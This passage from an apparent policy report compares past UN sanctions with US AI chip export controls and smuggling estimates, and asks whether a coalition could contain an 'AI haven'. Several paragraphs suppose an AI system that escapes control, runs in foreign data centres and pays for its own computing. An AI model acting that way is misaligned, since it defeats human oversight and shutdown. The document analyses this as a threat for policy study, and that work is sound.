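Experience with Iraq and Libya turned many governments against open-ended sanctions. From 2000 the Security Council often set an expiry date, as it did for the wider measures against the Taliban. To renew such sanctions, sponsors must win nine votes and avoid a veto every year, which gives them a reason to take other members' complaints seriously before they turn into defiance. If the Libyan sanctions had needed such a vote, the sponsors might have had to consider a trial in The Hague in 1994 instead of 1998. But the target also knows when the sanctions may end, and a single permanent member can end them by vetoing their renewal, as Russia did with the sanctions on Mali in August 2023, less than six years after they began.

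The rule that sanctions are permanent but their monitors temporary was meant to keep the experts accountable. It also gave opponents of the sanctions a way to end the monitoring. Russia could not repeal the measures on North Korea, but during the talks in 2024 it asked for them to have an expiry date too, and vetoed the panel's renewal when it did not get one. The sanctions committee on Iran has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* points out, so in September 2026 the panel was the only part of the system that Russia and China could end with a veto. Britain could still say afterwards that the sanctions were "binding on every Member State" (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026). Liberia had suggested in June that the Secretariat report on the sanctions in the meantime, without experts, but the Council would have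 had to agree to that as well.

Automatic restoration was the most ingenious of these rules. The negotiators of 2015 knew that Russia or China could veto any new sanctions on Iran, so they turned the question round:

1. A state taking part in the agreement notifies the Council that Iran is seriously failing to perform its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief from sanctions.
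3. If it adopts none, the earlier sanctions return.

Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions restored could veto the resolution in the second step. In September 2025 no permanent member needed to use its veto. Russia and China proposed a delay, but nine members voted against it and two abstained, leaving it five votes short.

The United States had already tried and failed to use the rule in August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members, including Britain and France, replied that the United States no longer had the right to use it, and no UN sanctions returned. The resolution's wording was the same in 2025, but the governments invoking the rule were still parties to the agreement and had the support of most of the Council.

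Even then, the rule could restore only the legal duty. Security Council Report (2025) noted beforehand that some analysts expected Russia and China to obstruct the committee and the panel, which would hamper the sanctions even if they were binding. Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, told RFE/RL that he would judge snapback by whether its sponsors recreated a panel of experts. After a year, they had not got any experts appointed.

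## What evasion of AI chip export controls shows

No coalition has yet tried to cut a state off from computing power because it harboured a dangerous AI system. The closest example is the US export controls on advanced AI chips, which began in October 2022 and are aimed mainly at China. The Security Council has never endorsed them, so the UN Charter does not oblige Malaysia and Singapore to apply them, whereas it did oblige Pakistan to apply the sanctions on the Taliban. The United States relies on its own law, which it extends to some foreign goods made with American technology, and on other governments' willingness to adopt similar rules.

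### What the controls cover

Developers train and run AI models on thousands of linked processors in data centres. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of the best of these chips sold on the open market. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung supply much of their fast memory. TSMC depends on American and Japanese equipment and on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. An embargo on new chips therefore needs the cooperation of about five supplier countries, far fewer than an embargo on oil or rifles would, but it becomes harder to enforce once the chips are on the market.

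The American rules have changed repeatedly, and not always in the same direction.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips for China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | More chips, and Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | Tighter |
| December 2024 | More foreign-made chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing scheme, which the next administration dropped in May | Never enforced |
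| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier limits | Tighter, until July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case decisions on the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries, and for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

In early December 2026, an exporter needs a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced AI chips to China. BIS normally refuses licences for Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS decides case by case on the H200 and weaker chips. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

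Since 19 November, exporters have also needed a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) names these five as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American companies can still supply their own data centres there if the exporter reports it.

### Estimates of smuggling

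The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think-tank, made the best-known early estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled into China. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips made up about a tenth of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a range from 1 to 40 percent. CNAS modelled shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and cloud companies that act as fronts and buy large lots directly, and ran the model many times with different values for the unknowns.

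*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's AI computing power but only 3 percent of the world's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would have come from smuggled chips.

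Epoch reached this figure from two directions:

1. It added up chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on the way to a buyer, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted doubtful allegations and then scaled up, on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave a median of 530,000.
2. It multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China by the volume each seemed to handle, which gave 700,000.

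The two results agree fairly well, but that is partly because both have very wide margins. The assumed detection rate comes from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody knows the rate for chips. Much of the dealer model's design and several of its inputs also come from CNAS, so the two organisations' estimates do not independently confirm each other.

Nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of diversions comes from two cases. One concerns servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, and the other Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres seemed to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. Epoch treated the cases as separate, but on 8 December 2026 prosecutors alleged that the defendants in the Supermicro case had diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants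 Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). If the same servers appear in both cases, Epoch counted them twice and its estimate is somewhat too high.

Customs records offer a way to check for evasion without relying on informants or indictments. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so importers there have less reason to hide them than exporters in Malaysia do. Two countries' trade figures seldom match exactly, since goods shipped through a third port can distort them, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way.

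Researchers who count only chips named in documents find a far smaller trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 such chips in six months. These are minimum figures, because little of the trade leaves a clear paper record.

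Epoch's yearly figures suggest that smuggled computing power can grow much faster than the number of chips smuggled. Unlike the ammunition smuggled to the Taliban, smuggled chips became more powerful from one year to the next. Their number rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, but their total computing power tripled because smugglers had moved on to Blackwell chips.

### The prosecutions

American prosecutors have brought a series of cases since 2025. Most of the quantities are still allegations.

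| Case | Quantity or value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers, March 2026 | $2.5 billion sold to a front company, of which at least $510 million reached China | Indictment |
| Owner of a California technology company, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | Arrest and charges |
| Hao Global, Texas, 2025 | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | Plea agreement |
| ALX Solutions, California, 2025 | About 1,600 H100s | Charges |
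| Janford Realtor, Florida, 2025 | 400 A100s, an older chip | Charges |

The quantities for these cases come from Epoch, except the figure for the October arrest, which comes from Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. The defendants in the largest case include a co-founder of Supermicro. The charges describe a fairly consistent pattern in which a company outside China orders servers as if for its own use, and intermediaries then send them on to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists seemingly legitimate companies, transit points in South-East Asia and relabelled goods among the common features.

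The sellers and middlemen in these cases are private businesses, as Early's work on sanctions busting would predict. No government has claimed a right to pass the chips on, and none needs to, because a transit state can let the servers through, as Pakistan did with sealed lorries.

### Rented computing power and the sponsor's own exceptions

Chinese companies obtained much of their American computing power lawfully. Since November 2023 they had been unable to buy restricted chips for a subsidiary abroad without a licence, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters. But they could generally rent the same chips from someone else's data centre. In March 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full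 of data, planning to build AI models on rented servers and take the models home without bringing any chips into China.

Epoch leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which includes them, puts the computing power available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). It attributes most of this to domestic companies' chips and remote access, and a smaller part to smuggling and legal imports. By that estimate, China would have kept most of its computing power even if the United States had stopped all smuggling.

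The November rule is meant to close this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points on the bureau's scale of processing performance, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Roughly 760 H100s provide that much. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future restrictions. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. The law firm also calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so courts may have to decide whether those rentals were evasion or lawful use of a gap in the rules.

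The United States has also chosen to let chips through. From December 2025 to May 2026, BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). That is nearly twice as many as Epoch thinks smugglers delivered in the previous two years. The records list the chips as approved but not shipped, and far fewer seem to have arrived. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, which would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips at $25,000 to $30,000 each. The company then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

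China was itself limiting these imports because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. In August 2026 it approved the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's American-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). China had restricted the weaker H20 in the same way a year earlier, after the United States lifted its own ban. Low legal sales are therefore poor evidence that the American controls are working.

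American officials have disagreed about how strict to be. The head of BIS pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In the Libyan case the sponsors stayed stricter than their partners for six years, but here the United States was approving sales to China while asking Malaysia to monitor every shipment. That must have made the request harder to justify in Kuala Lumpur.

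### How other governments have responded

The Netherlands and Japan have come closest to joining a coalition. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 both countries began to require licences for a range of other chipmaking equipment. When the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US controls over foreign-made machines, it exempted both countries because they had controls of their own. Both still allow sales of many older machines. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so the Dutch have a lot to lose from going further.

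South Korea and Taiwan have aligned mainly through their companies. Samsung and SK Hynix run large factories in China and need American permission to equip them, which gives the United States strong leverage over them. Their compliance may matter as much as the Dutch controls. Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory. TSMC told the United States in 2024 that it might have made chips that ended up with Huawei, and American investigators considered a fine of $1 billion or more. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei to its own list of companies to which exports require a licence.

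Malaysia has tightened its controls gradually, under American pressure. In March 2025 its trade minister said the United States had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that he had formed a task force to tighten the rules, according to Fortune (2025). That July the government began requiring permits to export or transship advanced American AI chips. It has not tried to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power, a business that helped bring the data centres to Malaysia.

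Singapore does not regard itself as bound to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but it can act against smugglers under its own criminal law. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived suppliers about where servers that may have contained Nvidia chips would go. Prosecutors later put the transactions at $390 million. Singapore's government said it was reviewing the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

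The Gulf states have bargained for access. G42, an Emirati AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024. During President Trump's visit to the region in May 2025, Nvidia signed deals to supply hundreds of thousands of chips to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates, according to the technology site Fudzilla (2025). The chips still need American licences. A government that expects more chips next year has a reason to keep this year's from being diverted, provided that the United States can tell whether it is doing so.

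The United States now also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. Under the November rule, their countries may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. These penalties would work much like secondary sanctions. They could also push a government towards Chinese suppliers, though Huawei makes so few chips that the government would wait a long time for a comparable number.

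### Location checks, customer checks and more inspectors

A chip can help to prove where it is by answering a signal from a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be on the Chinese mainland, which is about 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler who delays the answer can only make the chip seem farther away. Each chip must hold a secret key that nobody can copy, or another device could answer for it.

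Engineers have already demonstrated chip tracking on H100s, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment and Foster has nothing in writing, but the H100 demonstration makes his account easier to believe.

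The act would not necessarily lead to such checks. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require some security mechanism, and lets it choose among location signals, audits and other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so an owner who knew the date could prepare for the inspection. Rehman has no legal training, but the concern about advance notice applies to any inspection.

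The bill also rules out any requirement that would disable a chip or confine it to one area, as its supporters stress in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. A chip that turned up in China would therefore keep working. The United States could use location checks to learn which buyer had lost the chip and refuse that buyer next time. But the checks would do nothing to stop a Chinese customer from remotely using a chip that stays in Malaysia.

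Customer checks by cloud companies are meant to deal with that. The November rule requires data centres to look into their customers' direct and indirect ownership by Chinese companies. Shell companies can defeat a superficial check, and even a careful one may be inconclusive. C4ADS studied Megaspeed's ownership in detail and could say only that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. A cloud company has less time than C4ADS to spend on each customer, and it loses revenue if it finds a problem. But it can see how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access at once, which nobody can do with a smuggled chip.

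The simplest remedy would be to hire more inspectors. CNAS compared the bureau's enforcement budget of about $55 million with estimated profits of $140 million from just three smuggling cases. The White House asked for $313 million for the whole bureau for 2026, up from $191 million. CNAS also proposed rewards for informants, and in May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to create such rewards, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. Rewards seem well suited to this trade because a large diversion involves salespeople, warehouse staff and freight agents, any of whom might earn more by reporting it.

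Congress may soon settle some of this. In early December its leaders planned to add the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). China had denounced the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

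### Where the comparison fails

The United States wants to slow China's AI development and doesn't expect to stop it entirely. If China gets 3 percent of the world's computing power from smugglers, American companies can still keep a large lead. But someone trying to stop one particular AI system from running would have to consider whether the smuggled computing power was enough to run that system, however small its share of the world total.

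China is a much harder target than Libya or Afghanistan was. It has its own chip industry, thousands of companies with money to spend, and so much legitimate electronics trade with its neighbours that a few containers of servers are hard to detect. A small state would have none of these advantages. Smuggling estimates for China therefore probably overstate how many chips such a state could obtain, though it might need far fewer.

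The sponsor's motives also differ. American companies earn billions from China, and Nvidia lobbied the US government before it decided to allow H200 sales there. A state under sanctions for sheltering a dangerous system would have less support from exporters, unless it was already a major customer, as the Emirates is becoming.

The chip controls are evidence only about containment. The United States has not promised to lift them if China hands over a person or shuts down a system, so even if they worked perfectly, they would not show whether a government would give up an AI system in exchange for chips.

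## Would a coalition against an AI haven hold long enough?

An AI haven is a state that knowingly lets a dangerous AI system, or people building one, operate on its territory against the demands of others. Two hypothetical cases show how different such states could be.

A small state might host a rogue developer, a company that has moved its staff, money and chips there from a country with stricter rules. The government would get tax revenue, and perhaps early use of whatever the company builds. Like the Taliban, it would be sheltering people it could expel.

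A state might tolerate data centres where an AI system runs outside anyone's control and pays for its computing power by selling services online. The government could cut the electricity but chooses not to, because its own ministries use the same machines or because it fears how the system would respond. A state whose government doesn't know about the system, or can't find it, is not a haven. But outsiders might not be able to tell the difference, and sanctions can't make a government shut down a system it can't find.

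The case for sanctions against a haven makes four claims:

1. The haven needs supplies from outside, such as chips, spare parts, power equipment, network links, money and staff.
2. A coalition can deny it these supplies.
3. The coalition can keep this up for as long as the danger lasts.
4. Whatever leaks through does little harm.

Containment needs all four conditions to hold. Coercion can sometimes succeed without the last two. Libya handed over the Lockerbie suspects even though the sanctions against it were being violated and the coalition was close to breaking up.

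### What a haven has to import

The case for optimism is strongest for chips. The fullest plan for restricting them worldwide is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. It notes that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and that probably only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. No small state could build a substitute. But the chips a haven already owns keep working for several years, so an embargo limits the haven's growth long before it threatens its survival.

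Other supplies are easier to get. A state with gas or hydropower can generate its own electricity, and many countries make turbines and transformers. The MIRI draft counts networking, power and cooling equipment as AI hardware, but its export bans cover only chips and the machines that make them. A coalition would need a much wider embargo to block transformers, which would mean persuading more exporters and would do more harm to ordinary people.

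Money is unlikely to stop a well-funded developer. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of Nvidia's H100 chip at about $31,000, so buying 500 a month would cost about $190 million a year, plus smugglers' fees. A shortage of staff may limit it more. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world have the skills for frontier AI research, so visa bans and the threat of prosecution could make recruitment hard. These measures would have less effect on a team that had already moved together.

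A haven can also use chips without importing them, by renting time in a foreign data centre. An uncontrolled system is already trained, so it needs less than a developer does. It needs electricity, working chips and a network connection. Cutting the connection might contain it better than any chip embargo, but it would also cut off the country's banks and hospitals.

### Proposals for states that stay outside

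Before the MIRI draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The MIRI draft covers states that refuse to join in much more detail.

Its purpose is to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all mental tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans very large training runs and restricts research that could make smaller ones equally dangerous. A technical body would track chips and inspect the data centres that hold them. A state outside the agreement would face growing pressure:

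- Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or chipmaking equipment.
- Members would need permission to sell it any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better.
- Members could spy on it, and would have to help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against dangerous development there.
- If credible evidence showed that it was pursuing superintelligence, they could restrict its trade, freeze its assets, refuse its citizens visas and appeal to the Security Council.
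- As a last resort they could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware.

The draft would let non-members keep renting chips in member states because inspectors would already be monitoring those chips. Scher and colleagues add that members could also ban rentals if necessary.

The rule on 28-nanometre chips makes this embargo far broader than it first appears. Manufacturers have made such chips since about 2011, and almost every phone and laptop runs on more advanced ones. Traders could get permission, but somebody would have to process the requests and check where the goods went. Customs officers would struggle to find AI chips among other electronics, much as they would to find ammunition in Pakistan's sealed lorries.

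Scher and colleagues expect a coalition that includes both the United States and China to draw in nearly every other state by offering security and AI infrastructure and, where necessary, imposing economic sanctions. They may well be right that states would join, but members don't always comply. Pakistan belonged to the coalition against the Taliban and still kept the roads open. A better reason for optimism is that few potential patrons of an AI haven make advanced chips. Pakistan had ammunition to send the Taliban, but most of these patrons could only pass on chips they had bought from a coalition member.

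China is the main exception. Huawei produces only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia, which is far too little for China's own needs but would be plenty for a haven with 10,000 chips. A coalition without China would therefore have a supplier outside it from the start, and that supplier has a veto in the Security Council. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of a different treaty plan, concludes that any global regime depends on a deal with China and warns that the plan makes unrealistic assumptions about how a one-party state works.

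### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China held their first official AI dialogue under President Trump. After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, they announced further talks on the technology's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence" where China uses AI. Neither quoted passage mentions other states.

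The channel would let one government warn the other about a haven, but neither has promised to act on such a warning. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to disclose. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Xi's remark that the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI" was the closest either leader came to a common policy on third parties.

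When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even a precise rule would bind only the two countries' militaries, not a private developer in a third country.

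Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the same meeting President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The United States had tightened its chip controls on China just before the summit. In a coalition against a haven, it would be asking China to help deny the haven chips while withholding the best chips from China, and the Chinese government could reasonably ask for something in return.

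A coalition would need at least a shared description of a dangerous system, a procedure for deciding that a state was harbouring one, and a promise from each government not to supply that state. The 2026 talks have produced none of these in public. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the dialogue begin by establishing how to define urgent safety concerns, which would be a first step towards a shared description.

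MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual path to a full agreement between the two governments. They would start with joint commitments, such as not using AI to attack critical infrastructure, and go on to secure channels between officials, advance notice of big training runs and joint tests of inspection methods. Other states would join only after the two powers had settled binding limits, and persuading the holdouts would come last. On that timetable, if a haven appeared in the next few years, there would not yet be a coalition to oppose it.

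### How long it must last, and how fast it must start

Scher and colleagues say the halt might have to last for decades, until researchers can show they know how to make superintelligence safe. Few sanctions coalitions have lasted that long. Even the sanctions on North Korea are only twenty years old. The record is much more encouraging for a coalition that only has to hold for two or three years, for instance while governments secure their computer networks against a particular system.

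Sanctions also take time to begin. About five months passed between the demand for the Lockerbie suspects and the flight ban on Libya, and fifteen months between the embassy bombings of 1998 and the first measures against the Taliban. An AI developer could do a lot during such a delay. The draft sets shorter deadlines, giving a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, but these bind only members, so a haven that never joined would not have to respond.

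The draft's voting rules could also weaken it over time. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would act only by consensus. As training methods improve, smaller runs become dangerous, so the limits have to come down. The head of the technical body could lower them at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Either country could therefore keep an outdated limit in place by withholding consent, without breaking any rule or leaving the agreement.

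A member that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, during which the others may try to make sure that it doesn't keep the means to build superintelligence. This is stricter than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months. The notice period would help only if the departing state cooperated. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested nuclear weapons.

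Optimists reply that past coalitions are a poor guide because an AI haven would endanger every state. The two Lockerbie suspects posed little threat to people in Ghana or Zimbabwe, but a superintelligence that escaped control could harm people there as easily as in the United States. Third states would then have their own reason to enforce the sanctions, so the sponsors would need fewer threats and payments.

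This is a serious argument, but it has two weaknesses. First, a trader who sends 500 chips to a haven that already has 10,000 keeps all the profit and adds 5 percent to the haven's stock, so a government that tolerates him may think it has barely changed the overall danger. Second, governments have to believe in the danger. In 2026, Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media dismissed similar warnings from the head of Anthropic as "fearmongering" to help the United States. Both have since softened their tone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that senior staff at several leading AI companies signed a statement saying that every country is under pressure not to slow down alone and that the tools to coordinate do not yet exist.

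A disaster could change governments' minds quickly, as the September 11 attacks changed Pakistan's. But the coalition would then form only after the system it was meant to contain had done serious damage.

### A respectable reason to defy

Third states that defied the sanctions on Libya could appeal to due process, religion and humanitarian need. States that defied sanctions on an AI haven could most obviously appeal to unequal access to AI. Suppose a haven offered cheap medical or farming advice from a system more capable than any the coalition allowed. A poor country could say that it was using the system to save lives, and that two rich powers were using the sanctions to protect their lead.

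The MIRI draft would give such a government good arguments. Only the United States and China would start with a vote on the Executive Council. Other members could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them and adopt its own. Members could usually buy chips from one another, but every sale of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's unanimous approval, so two powers could decide whether a third country ever built its own chip industry.

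The draft also presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. The coalition would therefore not have to prove intent, which might be impossible. But the presumption also resembles the punishment before trial that Libya complained of. A member that attacked a data centre would have to publish its reasons and name its target, and the Council would review the attack. But the United States could veto the Council's finding on an American strike.

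However, both powers would also stop their own frontier training and admit each other's inspectors to many of the smaller runs that remained. These sacrifices would make it harder to accuse them of protecting a lead, and they fit Martin's finding that sponsors who accept heavy costs win more cooperation. The draft also offers third states something that the sanctions on Libya and the Taliban did not, since those that join can own AI chips and keep running existing models under supervision.

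The temptation to defect could still grow with time. Libyan oil was worth roughly as much to its buyers in the fifth year of sanctions as in the first, but a haven's AI services would become more attractive every year if the coalition froze its own AI progress while the haven kept improving. Generous exemptions for medicine and science would ease some of the grievance, as the pilgrim flights did in the Libyan case, but they could not make up for the lack of a system that the coalition refused to build.

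Third states may also be able to turn to China instead of the United States. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes China as courting other countries with open-source AI. These ties could bring many of China's partners into the coalition if China joined, but if it stayed out, the same partners could refuse American demands without losing much.

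### How much harm leakage does

A haven that started with 10,000 chips and smuggled in 500 more every month would have 22,000 after two years, 2.2 times as many. That flow would be modest, about 4 percent of CNAS's median estimate for smuggling into China in 2024.

Better methods can matter more than extra chips. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models on a single capability scale. Using three families of models trained in the same way, they estimated how much capability comes from extra computing power, and attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate is that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year, or about 36-fold over two years.

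| Assumption | Chips after two years | Gain from better methods | Effective training power (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage only | 22,000 | None | 2.2 |
| Shared gains only | 10,000 | 36 | 36 |
| Leakage and shared gains | 22,000 | 36 | 79 |
| Leakage and slower shared gains (threefold a year) | 22,000 | 9 | 20 |

A haven under a leaky embargo roughly doubles its training power in two years if the coalition keeps its research secret. If the coalition publishes its research, the haven's training power grows 36-fold in that time, even under a perfect embargo. Keeping research secret would therefore limit the haven much more than stopping chip smuggling.

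The table assumes that all the chips are equally powerful, that none fail, and that the haven can power and connect them all. If the smuggled chips were twice as powerful as the originals, the factor for leakage alone would be 3.4 instead of 2.2. If a tenth of the original chips failed each year, the haven would need about 80 of its 500 monthly chips to replace them. The factor of 2.2 also applies only to the last day. Over the whole two years, the haven would do about 1.6 times as much computing as it would without smuggling, because most of the extra chips arrive too late to contribute much.

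The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, which compounds to a factor of between 1 and 2,500 over two years. They also warn that the rate may depend on scale, so methods that help a company with hundreds of thousands of chips might do less for a haven with 10,000. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year.

A haven would not necessarily receive every improvement made elsewhere. Companies keep many of their methods secret, so the haven would depend on published papers, open models, new recruits and theft. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. If the agreement's members stopped looking for better training methods, there would be fewer improvements to share, although the haven's own researchers could still find some. No sanctions committee has had to police ideas, and the sanctions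 on Libya and the Taliban offer no guide to whether one could.

How much any of this matters depends on what would make the haven's system dangerous. If it became dangerous at twice its initial training power, smuggling alone would get it there in 20 months. Cutting the flow to 100 chips a month would delay that to more than eight years, so tighter enforcement would be well worth the effort. But with sixfold shared gains, the haven would get there in less than five months even without smuggling. If the danger depended instead on the haven's lead over everyone else, shared gains would matter less, because defenders would have them too.

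The original 10,000 chips may be the biggest problem. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would need two years to complete the smallest training run that their draft prohibits outright. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would need about 28 hours. A run ten times as large would take them 12 days, and would use roughly the amount of computing that GPT-4 was the first model to exceed. An embargo imposed after the haven had gathered its chips would come too late to stop such a run. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not from their share of the world's total.

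These figures are about training, so they apply better to the rogue developer than to the uncontrolled system. If a trained system is already dangerous, a haven only needs enough chips to run it. A haven that had enough on the first day of an embargo would still have enough even if the embargo were perfect.

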